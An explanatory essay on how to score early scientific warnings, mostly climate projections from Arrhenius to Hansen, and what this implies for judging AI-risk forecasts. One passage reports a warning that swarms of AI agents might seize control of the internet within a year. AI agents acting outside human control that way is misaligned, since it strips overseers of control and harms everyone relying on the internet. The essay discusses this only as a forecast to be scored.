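# How accurate early scientific warnings about slow-building global hazards were, and what that implies for forecasts of AI risk

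## What an early warning claims and how to score it

An early warning is a public claim by scientists that a named process will cause large harm, made before anyone has established that harm. Scientists have issued such warnings about global warming, rising seas, the ozone layer, antibiotic-resistant bacteria, asbestos, mass famine and variant CJD, a fatal brain disease that people caught by eating beef from infected cattle. The oldest warning dates from the 1890s, and most are now old enough that anyone can compare the prediction with the outcome.

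Researchers and company heads now issue warnings of much the same form about artificial intelligence, and few of the people who have to act on them can judge the technical arguments. UN News (2026) reported that governments are making consequential decisions about AI while the evidence changes fast and often conflicts. People in that position look for precedents. Oweke's *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* places the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI in the same institutional lineage as the IPCC, the body that assesses climate science for governments. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), the hosts and the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon discuss what AI policy could learn from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals. The treaty proposal in *What Would it Take to Stop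 the Development of Superintelligence?* also cites Montreal, with the caution that such precedents show only that states have done somewhat similar things before.

Others use history to decide whether to believe the warnings, and reach opposite conclusions. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that the people now forecasting catastrophe have been right about AI for ten years and deserve to be believed. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists failed prophecies, including the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent, and puts AI at the end of the list. Neither record quite fits its purpose. Bregman describes successes that are mostly forecasts of what AI would be able to do, but uses them to support a claim about what AI will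 do to people. The prophecies Mueller quotes give no numbers and no dates more specific than "soon". Comparing warnings fairly requires scoring the successes and the failures by the same rules.

### Mechanism, magnitude and timing

A complete warning makes claims about how the hazard causes harm (the mechanism), how large the harm will be (the magnitude), and when it will come (the timing).

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six months to a year AI agents working as a swarm might be able to seize control of the internet unless companies put more time into safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). The mechanism is a large number of agents acting together outside human control. The magnitude is control of the internet, and the timing is between March and September 2027. But "might be able to" describes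 an ability that agents could have without ever using, so a scorer would have to settle in advance what counts as the warning coming true. In its training slides on checking forecasts, ECMWF (2013), the European weather centre, likewise requires a forecaster to fix the area, time range and category of an event before anyone can call the forecast correct.

Any of the three claims can hold while another fails. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) recounts that they based this prediction only on atmospheric chemistry, before anyone had observed an ozone hole. The chemistry was right, but the hole over Antarctica still came as a surprise.

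In 1975 the geochemist Wallace Broecker correctly forecast warming, but partly for the wrong reasons. He predicted that a natural cooling was about to give way to warming, which carbon dioxide from industry would amplify, and warming followed within two years. Part of his reasoning was to extend into the future the 80- and 180-year temperature cycles that other scientists had found in an ice core from Camp Century, Greenland. Those cycles turned out to be a local North Atlantic effect, and the National Center for Science Education notes that the 80-year solar cycle thought to lie behind them does not exist. In *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*, Broecker later called his analysis flawed and attributed its success to "dumb luck".

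A forecast can also get the magnitude right by accident. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* that several models from the 1970s overstated how strongly the climate responds to outside influences, and left out all of those influences except carbon dioxide. The two errors offset each other, so the projected temperatures were close to the measured ones.

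These accidents are why the mechanism should be graded separately, in words, according to which links of the causal chain later measurements confirmed. A forecast that came true through a wrong mechanism gives little reason to trust the next forecast from the same source. Anyone who still believed in Broecker's 80-year cycle would have expected natural cooling to return about forty years later.

### Measuring the size, the date and the notice given

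Magnitude and timing can be scored numerically. The magnitude ratio is the predicted size of an effect divided by its observed size over the same period. A ratio of 1 is a perfect score, and a ratio of 2 means the forecaster predicted twice the observed effect. The timing error is the predicted date minus the actual date, in years, so a negative value means the forecaster expected the event too early.

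Lead time is the number of years from a warning to the first detection of the effect, the first binding action against it, or the first serious harm. It is separate from accuracy. The handbook *Forecast verification* likewise distinguishes a forecast's accuracy, meaning how closely it matches what happened, from its value, meaning how much it helps someone make a decision. An accurate forecast that arrives after the last chance to act has no value in this sense.

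Suppose that in 1970 a chemist warns that an industrial compound leaking into the sea will kill herring larvae and cut the world's herring catch by 30 percent by 2000. In this invented case, surveys first detect a decline in 1988, and fishing ports start to fail in 1998. The catch has fallen by 20 percent by 2000, and the drop reaches the predicted 30 percent in 2012. A treaty bans the compound in 2015.

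| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude ratio in 2000 | 30 ÷ 20 | 1.5 |
| Timing error | 2000 − 2012 | −12 years |
| Lead time to detection | 1988 − 1970 | 18 years |
| Lead time to serious harm | 1998 − 1970 | 28 years |
| Lead time to binding action | 2015 − 1970 | 45 years |

The chemist overstated the effect by half and was twelve years early, yet governments still had 28 years to prevent the first serious harm. They took 45 years to adopt binding measures. A long lead time between a warning and binding action is therefore no credit to anyone, because it reflects a slow response. The real ozone case moved much faster. Scientists discovered the hole in 1985, 11 years after the 1974 paper, and the treaty followed two years later.

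The ratio of 1.5 and the error of −12 years partly measure the same mistake, since a curve that rises late is also too low on any fixed date. Both are still worth reporting. According to ECMWF's slides, a single figure for overall error doesn't show how much of it comes from timing and how much from size. The two matter for different decisions, since a government needs the size to decide how high to build a sea wall and the date to decide when to start.

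Both measures fail in some cases. If the harm never appears, the observed size is zero and the ratio is meaningless. If the predicted date has passed and the event has not happened, we can give only a minimum for the timing error, which grows every year.

### When the driver takes another path

Most warnings about slow hazards depend on a driver, the human activity that contributes to the hazard, such as emissions, drug use or computing power. A conditional forecast states what will follow if the driver takes a particular path. It can go wrong because the science is wrong or because people behaved differently than the forecaster assumed. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that a model with perfect physics would still have projected the wrong temperature if its makers had assumed 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2020, as some did.

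Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, express the gap between forecast and outcome as the sum of model error and scenario error. Model error is the forecast minus what the assumed driver would really have caused. Scenario error is what the assumed driver would really have caused minus the actual outcome.

In the herring case, suppose the chemist assumed that 100,000 tonnes would leak by 2000, but only 80,000 did. If damage is proportional to the leak and 80,000 tonnes cut the catch by 20 percent, 100,000 tonnes would have cut it by 25 percent. The forecast of 30 percent was therefore 10 points too high, with 5 points (30 − 25) from the chemist's biology and 5 (25 − 20) from the assumed leak. If the chemist had instead forecast a fall of 20 percent, the magnitude ratio would have been a perfect 1.0, but only because the biology made the forecast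 5 points too low and the assumed leak made it 5 points too high. Howerton and Lessler recommend adding the two errors without their signs, which gives 10 points of error for both forecasts and shows that the second was accurate by luck.

The 25 can't be observed, because it is what would have happened on a path the world did not take. Howerton and Lessler describe three ways around this. The first is to score only forecasts whose assumed path came close to the real one, which excludes many forecasts and leaves the scorer to decide what counts as close. The second is to rerun the old model with the real driver, which works only if whoever reruns it leaves out everything learned since. The third is to estimate from other data how the outcome responds to the driver. The second and third methods work best with many parallel cases, such as fifty American states with different vaccination rates,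 but a global hazard provides only one case.

Climate scientists can test a model's physics with only one planet to observe because warming is roughly proportional to radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance that added gases cause. Hausfather and colleagues could therefore compare each old model's warming per unit of forcing with the observed value. Their best-known example is the middle scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988. It overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, a magnitude ratio of 1.54, but its forcing also grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives a ratio of roughly 1.2 for warming per unit of forcing, which Hausfather and colleagues found consistent with observations, given the uncertainty in the measurements.

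This way of scoring can let a forecaster blame any miss on the driver. To limit that, the original warning must give the driver's assumed path in numbers, and the driver forecast must be scored separately. Early climate modellers did worse on the driver forecast, because most of them overestimated future carbon dioxide. A minister who planned in 1988 for Hansen's middle scenario, which Hansen's team called perhaps the most plausible, would have planned for half again as much warming as occurred, whether the error came from the driver forecast or the climate model.

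### When people act on the warning

Amodei's "unless" makes that warning conditional as well. If companies do devote more time to safeguards and the harm he warned of does not occur in 2027, the warning will not have been refuted. The harm may even have been avoided because people acted on the warning, which would make the forecast self-defeating.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes the problem as aiming at a target that moves with every shot. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 60 percent chance if nobody issues a forecast, and that every ten points a forecaster announces prompt enough precaution to lower the real chance by five. Announcing 60 percent lowers the real chance to 30, so the forecast is wrong, but announcing 40 percent lowers it to 40, so the forecast is right. A reader's comment under the essay argues that some announcement will always be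 accurate in this way as long as the real chance changes smoothly with the announced one. If the response comes in a jump, there can be no accurate announcement. For example, if governments do nothing when the announced chance is below 50 percent, the real chance stays at 60 and the forecast is too low. If they impose a ban at 50 percent or above that cuts the real chance to 5, any forecast in that range is too high.

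An accurate forecast is therefore usually possible, but a worried scientist may not want to make it. In the smooth example, the accurate forecast of 40 percent leaves the world in more danger than the inaccurate forecast of 60 percent. The essay suggests that this is why climate scientists often sound more pessimistic in the popular press than in their papers. It proposes publishing two conditional forecasts, one assuming no response and one assuming the response the forecaster expects. This might also reduce some of the disagreement over AI risk, where people's estimates may rest on different unstated assumptions about whether there will be strict regulation.

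A prevented harm should not automatically count as a miss, because that would penalize the warnings that worked best. Nor should it automatically count as a hit, because then any false alarm (a hazard that was absent or negligible all along) could pass for a success. Crediting the warning requires other evidence: that scientists had measured the mechanism at work before anyone acted, that the driver fell afterwards, or that places that did little fared worse. *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* raises that last test for the Year 2000 computer bug. Repairs can explain a calm New Year in countries that spent heavily on them, but not in countries that didn't. A warning counts as a miss if the harm did not come even though the driver never fell.

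Forecasts stated as probabilities are even harder to score. Mueller observes that people who give AI a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can declare themselves 90 percent right if humanity survives. The complaint is partly fair. Survival has a 90 percent chance if the risk is 10 percent and a 99 percent chance if the risk is 1 percent, so it gives little evidence about which estimate is better. But the steps a forecaster expects on the way to the catastrophe can be scored sooner.

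### Which warnings qualify

Four conditions make a past warning useful for comparison with AI: the hazard is global, it builds up slowly, the warning gives a date and a quantity, and people can now check the outcome. Hausfather and colleagues applied a similar standard to climate models, accepting early papers only if they projected carbon dioxide and gave temperatures for at least two future points in time. They also excluded the projections in the IPCC's 2007 report from their main analysis, because ten years of measurements were too few to separate a trend from natural variation.

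Warming, sea level, ozone and famine meet all four conditions reasonably well. Antibiotic resistance does not fully meet the condition on quantity, because the early warning had no numbers in it, and variant CJD does not fully meet the one on reach, because most of its victims lived in Britain. Famous warnings are also a biased sample, since people remember the ones that came true. Most cases in the best-known collection, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), are hazards that proved real after governments had ignored them.

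## Carbon dioxide and warming from 1896 to 1979: the size right, the date wrong

Global warming is the oldest of these cases, and its mechanism is simple enough to put into a formula. Sunlight passes through the air and heats the ground, which gives off the heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide (CO2) and water vapour absorb much of this radiation and send part of it back down, so most of the heat that reaches space escapes from high in the atmosphere, where the air is thin. Extra CO2 raises this height. The higher air is colder and radiates less, so the Earth takes in more energy than it loses and warms until the two balance again.

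The IPCC's 2021 assessment puts this initial imbalance, the radiative forcing, at about 3.9 watts per square metre for a doubling of CO2, compared with the roughly 240 that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. Climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling eventually causes. The forcing alone would produce only a little over 1°C of it, and the rest comes from feedbacks, which are effects of warming that cause further warming or cooling. Warmer air holds more water vapour, for example, and melting snow exposes darker ground. Clouds also change, in ways that are still hard to calculate.

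If S is the climate sensitivity, and CO2 rises from a concentration C0 to C, then

warming ≈ S × log2(C/C0).

The logarithm is the number of doublings, so it equals 1 if the concentration doubles and 2 if it quadruples. Each doubling adds about the same warming because the air already holds enough CO2 to block the wavelengths it absorbs best. Additional CO2 absorbs mainly at the edges of this range, and each doubling widens the blocked range by about the same amount.

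### Arrhenius's calculation

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate of climate sensitivity in 1896, while trying to explain the ice ages. He needed to know how strongly CO2 and water vapour absorb heat from a body as warm as the ground, but he could not afford the apparatus to measure it. In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, he instead used the astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the full moon. The moon's rays cross more air when it is low, so comparing measurements taken with the moon at different heights shows how much heat the gases absorb.

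Arrhenius then calculated the temperature change for bands of latitude ten degrees wide, in four seasons and at five other levels of CO2. After each first result, he increased the water vapour to keep relative humidity constant and calculated again, so that the estimate included the most important feedback. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, estimates that this took between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations. The warming for doubled CO2 ranged from 4.95°C near the Equator to 6.05°C in the far north, according to Ponce, in *The science of global warming*. Arrhenius also found that the relationship is logarithmic, with temperature rising in equal steps when CO2 is multiplied by equal factors.

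Arrhenius's figure was too high, although he wrote that he would rather slightly underestimate the effect than overestimate it. According to *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming* (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016), a likely cause is that Langley's instrument was accurate only at wavelengths below 3 micrometres, while one of CO2's main absorption bands is at 15 micrometres. Arrhenius lowered the estimate to 4°C in his popular book *Worlds in the Making* (1908).

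### The saturation objection

By then most specialists thought the idea was wrong. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published an experiment in which his assistant sent infrared radiation through a tube of CO2. The tube held somewhat less of the gas than a column of air reaching to the top of the atmosphere. When the assistant reduced the gas by a third, the amount of radiation that got through hardly changed. Absorption seemed to be saturated, meaning that a little CO2 already blocked all the radiation the gas could, so adding more would make no difference. Water vapour strengthened the objection, because on the instruments of the time its absorption bands appeared to cover those of CO2 completely.

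*The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, explains what was wrong with this. The measurement was poor, since the assistant reported a change of at most 0.4 percent, while a modern calculation gives about 1 percent. But the reasoning would have failed even with a perfect measurement. The tube held a single slab of gas, while the atmosphere is a stack of layers, and the thin upper layers control how much heat escapes to space. Adding CO2 to those layers matters even if the air near the ground blocks all the heat radiation.

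Arrhenius gave much of this answer himself, pointing out that the upper air is very dry and that the absorption bands of carbon dioxide and water vapour do not fully overlap, but few scientists noticed. As late as 1951, a standard American reference work on meteorology stated that scientists had abandoned the theory because water vapour already absorbed the same radiation.

Better measurements in the 1940s and 1950s, many of them funded by the American military, changed this. They showed that at the low pressures of the upper air, each broad absorption band is a cluster of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the strongest lines of CO2 do not exactly overlap those of water vapour. In 1952 the physicist Lewis Kaplan used a computer to show that more CO2 must change the balance of radiation in the upper atmosphere. Until then, for about fifty years, anyone who relied on the majority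 view of specialists would have concluded that Arrhenius's mechanism had been refuted.

### Later estimates of sensitivity

Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, revived the theory in 1938. He divided the atmosphere into layers, used better absorption data than Langley's, and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 2°C of warming. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a digital computer to calculate how radiation passes through each layer and got 3 to 4°C.

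Both figures look good today, but partly by luck. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, point out that Callendar and Plass held air temperature fixed and calculated only how much the extra downward radiation would heat the ground. In reality, rising air carries much of that heat away. They also say that neither man used Arrhenius's insight about water vapour, though Anderson and colleagues count that insight as part of Callendar's model.

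Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, working at a US government laboratory, dealt with both problems in 1967. Their model represented the whole globe as a single column of air. Whenever the computed temperature fell too steeply with height, the program mixed heat upwards, as rising air does. Doubling CO2 warmed the surface by about 2.4°C when relative humidity was held constant, but by only 1.3°C when the amount of water vapour was held constant. Plass's 3 to 4°C was therefore more than twice what the processes in his calculation should have produced. It was close to the modern value because he had also left out a feedback that adds warming, which offset the overestimate.

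In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney reviewed the available three-dimensional climate models. Manabe's gave about 2°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and James Hansen's gave about 4°C. The panel allowed half a degree of error on each side, for a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most probable value.

| Estimate | Method | Warming for doubled CO2 | Ratio to 3°C |
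| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhenius, 1896 | Absorption of moonlight, constant relative humidity | 5–6°C | 1.8 |
| Arrhenius, 1908 | Revised figure | 4°C | 1.3 |
| Callendar, 1938 | Layered atmosphere, heat balance at the ground | 2°C | 0.7 |
| Plass, 1956 | Computed radiation in each layer, heat balance at the ground | 3–4°C | 1.2 |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | Column of air with vertical mixing | 2.4°C | 0.8 |
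| Charney panel, 1979 | Review of three-dimensional models | 3°C (1.5–4.5) | 1.0 |

The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The ratios in the table compare each early estimate with that best estimate, because nobody can observe climate sensitivity directly. All the early estimates are within a factor of two of the 2021 figure. The uncertainty took much longer to shrink, and in 2013 the IPCC still gave the Charney panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

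### Trying the formula on the real rise in CO2

All Our Yesterdays' *December 11, 1895* (2022), a blog post on climate history, gives a CO2 concentration of 295 parts per million (ppm) for 1895 and about 419 ppm for late 2022. That is a 1.42-fold rise, or about half a doubling (log2(1.42) = 0.506).

- With Arrhenius's sensitivity of about 5.5°C, the warming should be 5.5 × 0.506 = 2.8°C.
- With the modern value of 3°C, it should be 3 × 0.506 = 1.5°C.

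The world had in fact warmed by about 1.2°C by 2022, according to the World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022). (At today's concentration of roughly 430 ppm, the two results would be 3.0 and 1.6°C.)

Neither result should match the measured warming exactly. The formula gives the warming reached once the deep ocean has warmed too, which takes centuries, so actual temperatures lag behind it. The formula also includes only CO2. The IPCC's 2021 figures imply that methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and industrial gases such as chlorofluorocarbons have together added about 1.6 watts per square metre of forcing. Aerosols, the fine particles that come largely from burning fuel, have removed about 1.1 by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds.

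These effects partly cancel, so 1.5°C is fairly close to 1.2°C. They also make observed warming a loose test of sensitivity, since strong aerosol cooling can mask a high sensitivity. Still, for Arrhenius's 5.5°C to be right, the oceans and aerosols would have to be delaying or offsetting more than half of the warming expected from CO2.

### Why the dates were wrong

Arrhenius's sensitivity was less than twice the modern value, but his date was wrong by centuries at least. He relied on a calculation by his colleague Arvid Högbom that the world burned about 500 million tons of coal a year, releasing about a thousandth as much CO2 as the air already held. At that rate CO2 would double in 1,000 years if all of it stayed in the air, and Archer and Pierrehumbert give 1,000 years as Arrhenius's forecast. AIP and Anderson and colleagues give 3,000 years. Arrhenius expected the sea to absorb five-sixths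 of any added gas, which would lengthen 500 years to 3,000. Crawford gives 3,000 years for a world without oceans and 500 for the real one, which must be the wrong way round because absorption by the sea can only slow the rise.

By 2022 CO2 was 42 percent above its 1895 level. At a steady pace of one doubling in 3,000 years, it would have reached that level around 3157, about 1,135 years later than it did. With the 1,000-year figure, the projected date is still about 290 years too late.

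Arrhenius's view of the oceans explains only part of his error about the date. Even if every ton of CO2 had stayed in the air, burning coal at the 1896 rate would have raised the concentration by less than 13 percent by 2022. His larger mistake was assuming that the rate would stay the same. Fossil fuels now release more than twenty times as much CO2 each year as coal did in 1896, an increase that required growth of only about 2.5 percent a year. Arrhenius saw the start of this growth, and by 1908 he was writing that warming might appear within a few centuries.

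Thirty years later, Callendar also assumed that emissions would stay constant. He had good evidence that CO2 was already rising, and his estimates of past concentrations agree well with measurements of air trapped in old ice. But Archer and Pierrehumbert find that his curve for future CO2 shows roughly a doubling in a thousand years. He expected only 0.16°C of warming by the end of the twentieth century. The actual figure was about 0.6°C, which gives a magnitude ratio (predicted to actual) of 0.27.

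When Anderson and colleagues reran Callendar's model with the real changes in greenhouse gases and aerosols, it produced 0.52°C of warming. So 0.36°C of his 0.44°C shortfall came from his inputs and 0.08°C from the model itself. This split slightly understates the model's errors, because the model ignores the ocean's delay and assumes that temperature adjusts at once to each change in CO2. That makes the computed warming too high, which partly offsets the error from a sensitivity that was too low.

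Scientists were still assuming constant emissions decades after Callendar's paper. Plass assumed emissions would stay at their 1950s level when he forecast warming of 1.1°C per century. In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle made the same assumption and calculated that CO2 would level off after a few centuries, having risen by at most 40 percent. As late as 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought that if CO2 kept rising at its current rate, it might cause 2°C of warming over 400 years at worst.

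Revelle had nevertheless found the flaw in the belief that the sea would quickly absorb the extra gas. Dissolved CO2 makes seawater more acidic, which drives some of the gas back out, so the surface layer can hold only about a tenth of what a simple calculation suggests. In 1959 the Swedish meteorologists Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson combined this chemistry with exponential industrial growth and forecast that CO2 would rise about 25 percent by 2000. The concentration in 2000 was about 370 ppm, 25 percent above the 1895 level and 32 percent above the pre-industrial 280 ppm, so their magnitude ratio is between 0.8 and 1.0. Getting the date roughly right required a better account of the oceans and a realistic view of industrial growth, which had been visible in coal statistics throughout the period.

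### When the forecast became a warning

Arrhenius and Callendar thought warming would be good. Arrhenius said in an 1896 lecture that it would let distant descendants live "under a warmer sky", and in his 1908 book, quoted in *Distillations* magazine, he looked forward to "more equable and better climates". The physicist Walther Nernst imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the Earth. Callendar expected better harvests in the north and an indefinite delay to the next ice age. He had little reason to predict harm, since he expected only 0.16°C of warming by 2000. Neither Arrhenius's work nor Callendar's was an early warning, because neither man predicted harm.

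The warnings began in the 1950s. AIP reports that Plass called climate change potentially "a serious problem to future generations", though he thought the problem was several centuries away, and that Revelle told journalists and officials to take it seriously. Both men also predicted that, if they were right, warming would stand out from natural variation around the start of the 21st century. That forecast proved accurate. In 2001 the world's climate scientists announced that they had unequivocally detected the warming. The lead time from Plass's 1956 paper to detection was 45 years.

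The Charney panel's warning came only 22 years before that announcement. The panel pointed out that the oceans could delay the warming by decades. According to the foreword to its report, a policy of waiting for visible proof might therefore mean waiting until it was too late.

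## Temperature projections of 1970 to 2007 checked against measurements

By 1979, when the Charney panel put climate sensitivity at about 3°C, several scientists had already combined a sensitivity estimate with a forecast of future CO2 to calculate how much the world would warm by particular years. Because these projections gave dates, anyone can compare them with thermometer readings.

Hausfather and colleagues checked every projection they could find against measured temperatures. Eleven papers from 1970 to 1993 gave the temperatures and CO2 levels they needed, and contained 14 projections. The main projections from the IPCC's 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports brought the total to 17. The team scored each projection only from its year of publication to 2017, or to the last year it covered, so modellers got no credit for matching temperatures they already knew. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers,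 works at the NASA institute where James Hansen built some of the models, but the team published its data and code, so others can check the results. The comparison makes the models' trends look about 7 percent too high, because the models give air temperatures everywhere while the measured records use water temperatures at sea.

### Two tests and a skill score

Hausfather and colleagues first compared the projected warming per decade with the measured warming. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this criterion, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

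The second test compares the warming per unit of radiative forcing, to allow for wrong guesses about emissions. The team expressed the result as the warming to expect at the time CO2 doubles, before the deep ocean has caught up:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing),

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing they assumed for doubled CO2. For instance, if forcing grows by 0.4 watts per square metre in a decade and the temperature rises by 0.2°C, the implied response is 3.7 × 0.5, or 1.85°C. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed this test.

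The second test is also easier to pass because its margins of error are wide. Scientists know past forcing much less precisely than past temperature, mainly because of aerosols. A 1970 projection by Syukuro Manabe passed even though its score could lie anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

That score, the skill score, compares a projection's error with the error of a forecast that nothing will change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of predicting no change).

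A perfect projection scores 1, and a projection that does worse than predicting no change scores below 0. For a single trend, the formula reduces to 1 minus the distance of the magnitude ratio from 1. A projection of half the actual warming and a projection of one and a half times the actual warming both score 0.5. The average was 0.69 on both tests, so a typical projection missed by about 31 percent of the observed value. (These averages include the IPCC's 2007 projection, but leaving it out hardly changes them.)

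A forecast of no change is easy to beat, since any projection of more than zero and less than twice the actual warming is more accurate. Extending the recent trend is often harder to beat, but it would have done badly in the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. RealClimate found that Hansen's 1981 projection was more accurate than both.

The two averages are the same, but many individual scores changed a great deal between the tests, as this selection shows.

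| Projection | Years scored | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manabe, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1975–2010 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Schneider and Thompson, 1981 | 1981–2017 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
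| Hansen, 1981, Scenario 1 | 1981–2017 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

### Hansen's projections of 1981 and 1988

In *Climate impact of increasing atmospheric carbon dioxide* (1981), Hansen and six colleagues wrote that the world would probably warm in the 1980s and that the warming from CO2 should stand out from natural variation by the end of the century. Both forecasts came true. One of the paper's scenarios has the highest score of all 17 projections on the first test, 0.93, or an error of about 7 percent. RealClimate, however, found that the paper underestimated the observed trend by about 30 percent, and *How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017) put the shortfall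 at about 20 percent for 1970 to 2016. The result depends on which scenario and years are compared.

In 1988 Hansen's team used one of the first three-dimensional climate models to project temperatures under three scenarios. Forcing grew exponentially in Scenario A, grew roughly linearly in Scenario B, and stopped growing after 2000 in Scenario C. Hansen presented the results to the US Senate that June and said he was 99 percent sure that greenhouse warming had already begun.

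Scenario B, the middle one, projected about 54 percent more warming than occurred between 1988 and 2017. Its skill score should therefore be 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, close to the published 0.48, which is a median over five temperature records. The scenario's forcing grew 27 percent too fast, and correcting for this lowers the ratio of projected to observed warming from 1.54 to 1.21. The skill score on the second test should then be 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, which matches the published score.

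Scenario B had 401 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide for 2016, slightly below the actual 404. In *30 years after Hansen's testimony*, Gavin Schmidt (2018) shows that the scenario had too much methane, nitrous oxide and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The excess methane and nitrous oxide roughly made up for other human influences that the model left out, so the excess CFCs account for nearly all of the overshoot in forcing. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, and the climate forecast was too high partly because governments, acting on warnings about ozone, agreed in Montreal in 1987 to phase out CFCs.

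The remaining 21 percent probably comes from the model itself. Its climate sensitivity was 4.2°C, and Schmidt estimates that about 3.6°C would have fitted the measurements better.

Scenarios A and C show that the second test does not perfectly isolate a model's physics. The same model produced all three projections, so all three should show the same warming per unit of forcing. The results differ because the ocean takes time to warm. In Scenario A, forcing grew almost twice as fast as it really did, so temperatures lagged behind and this ratio came out too low. In Scenario C, forcing levelled off while the ocean was still warming from earlier increases, so the ratio came out too high and the score fell to 0.28. The test's correction for forcing works only for projections whose forcing grew at roughly the real pace.

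The IPCC's 1990 projection, like Scenario B, assumed forcing that grew too fast. Correcting for the IPCC's 55 percent excess raises its projection's skill from 0.63 to 0.86. A skill of 0.63 implies an overshoot of about 37 percent, but Hausfather's 2017 article gives 17 percent for the same projection because it counts from 1970 and so includes twenty years that were already past when the IPCC published. Scenario B's overshoot is also smaller when counted from 1970, at about 30 percent instead of 54 percent from 1988. Scores that start from the publication date are a better measure of how well people can forecast.

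### Whether emissions should count against the forecaster

Critics of these projections object to correcting them. They argue that a public forecast names a date and an emissions path and should be judged on both. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Thirty Years On, How Well Do Global Warming Predictions Stand Up?*, Michaels and Maue (2018) declared that temperatures had most closely followed Scenario C, in which the world capped emissions in 2000. Emissions had kept rising, which suggested to them that the model was too sensitive.

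McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, objected to using 2017 as the comparison year. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had just raised measured temperatures, and Hansen's team had included a hypothetical large volcanic eruption in 1995 in Scenarios B and C. They argued that such mismatches made the measured and projected temperatures artificially close. Comparing trends over several decades reduces this problem because a single warm year counts for less.

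A more careful criticism came from Climate Audit, a blog that has long disputed the work of climate scientists. Its post *Hansen 1988* (2008) separates Hansen's skill at forecasting emissions from the skill of his model. It accepts Scenario B as a reasonable basis for judging the model and suggests that NASA rerun the old program with the actual greenhouse gas figures. To judge Hansen's emissions forecasts, it proposes a mixture of Scenarios A and B, because he had told Congress in 1987 that the world was probably on a course between the two.

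Climate Audit's *Thoughts on Hansen et al 1988* (2008) also criticizes how the scenarios were presented. Hansen's Senate testimony called Scenario A "business as usual", but CFCs came to contribute nearly twice as much forcing as CO2 in that scenario, and neither the text nor the graphs of the 1988 paper made this clear. According to Climate Audit, the paper's main graph also continued only Scenario A to 2050. A senator could easily have mistaken Scenario A, the extreme case, for the expected one.

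Schmidt replies that Hansen's team chose the three scenarios to bracket the likely range, and nobody expected any to match the real world exactly. The claim to test is that rising greenhouse gases would cause substantial warming, and they did. Hausfather and colleagues add that climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee economic growth, new technology and political decisions.

The reply is sound for the model's physics, but it does not help anyone who had to plan for a particular year. The modellers' errors about emissions were also mostly overestimates. Some projections overstated the CO2 concentration by as much as 40 ppm, and some had it rising up to twice as fast as it did. Forecasters from Arrhenius to Revelle had expected emissions not to grow, but their successors had seen decades of rapid growth and expected too much.

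### Errors that cancelled

Correcting for emissions lowered the scores of several early projections. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection fell from 0.91 to 0.41 and Manabe's from 0.84 to 0.51. The scores dropped because errors in the 1970s models had offset each other. Both men assumed that the world warms as soon as CO2 rises, with no delay from the ocean, which made the warming per unit of forcing too high. They also counted only CO2, which made the forcing too low.

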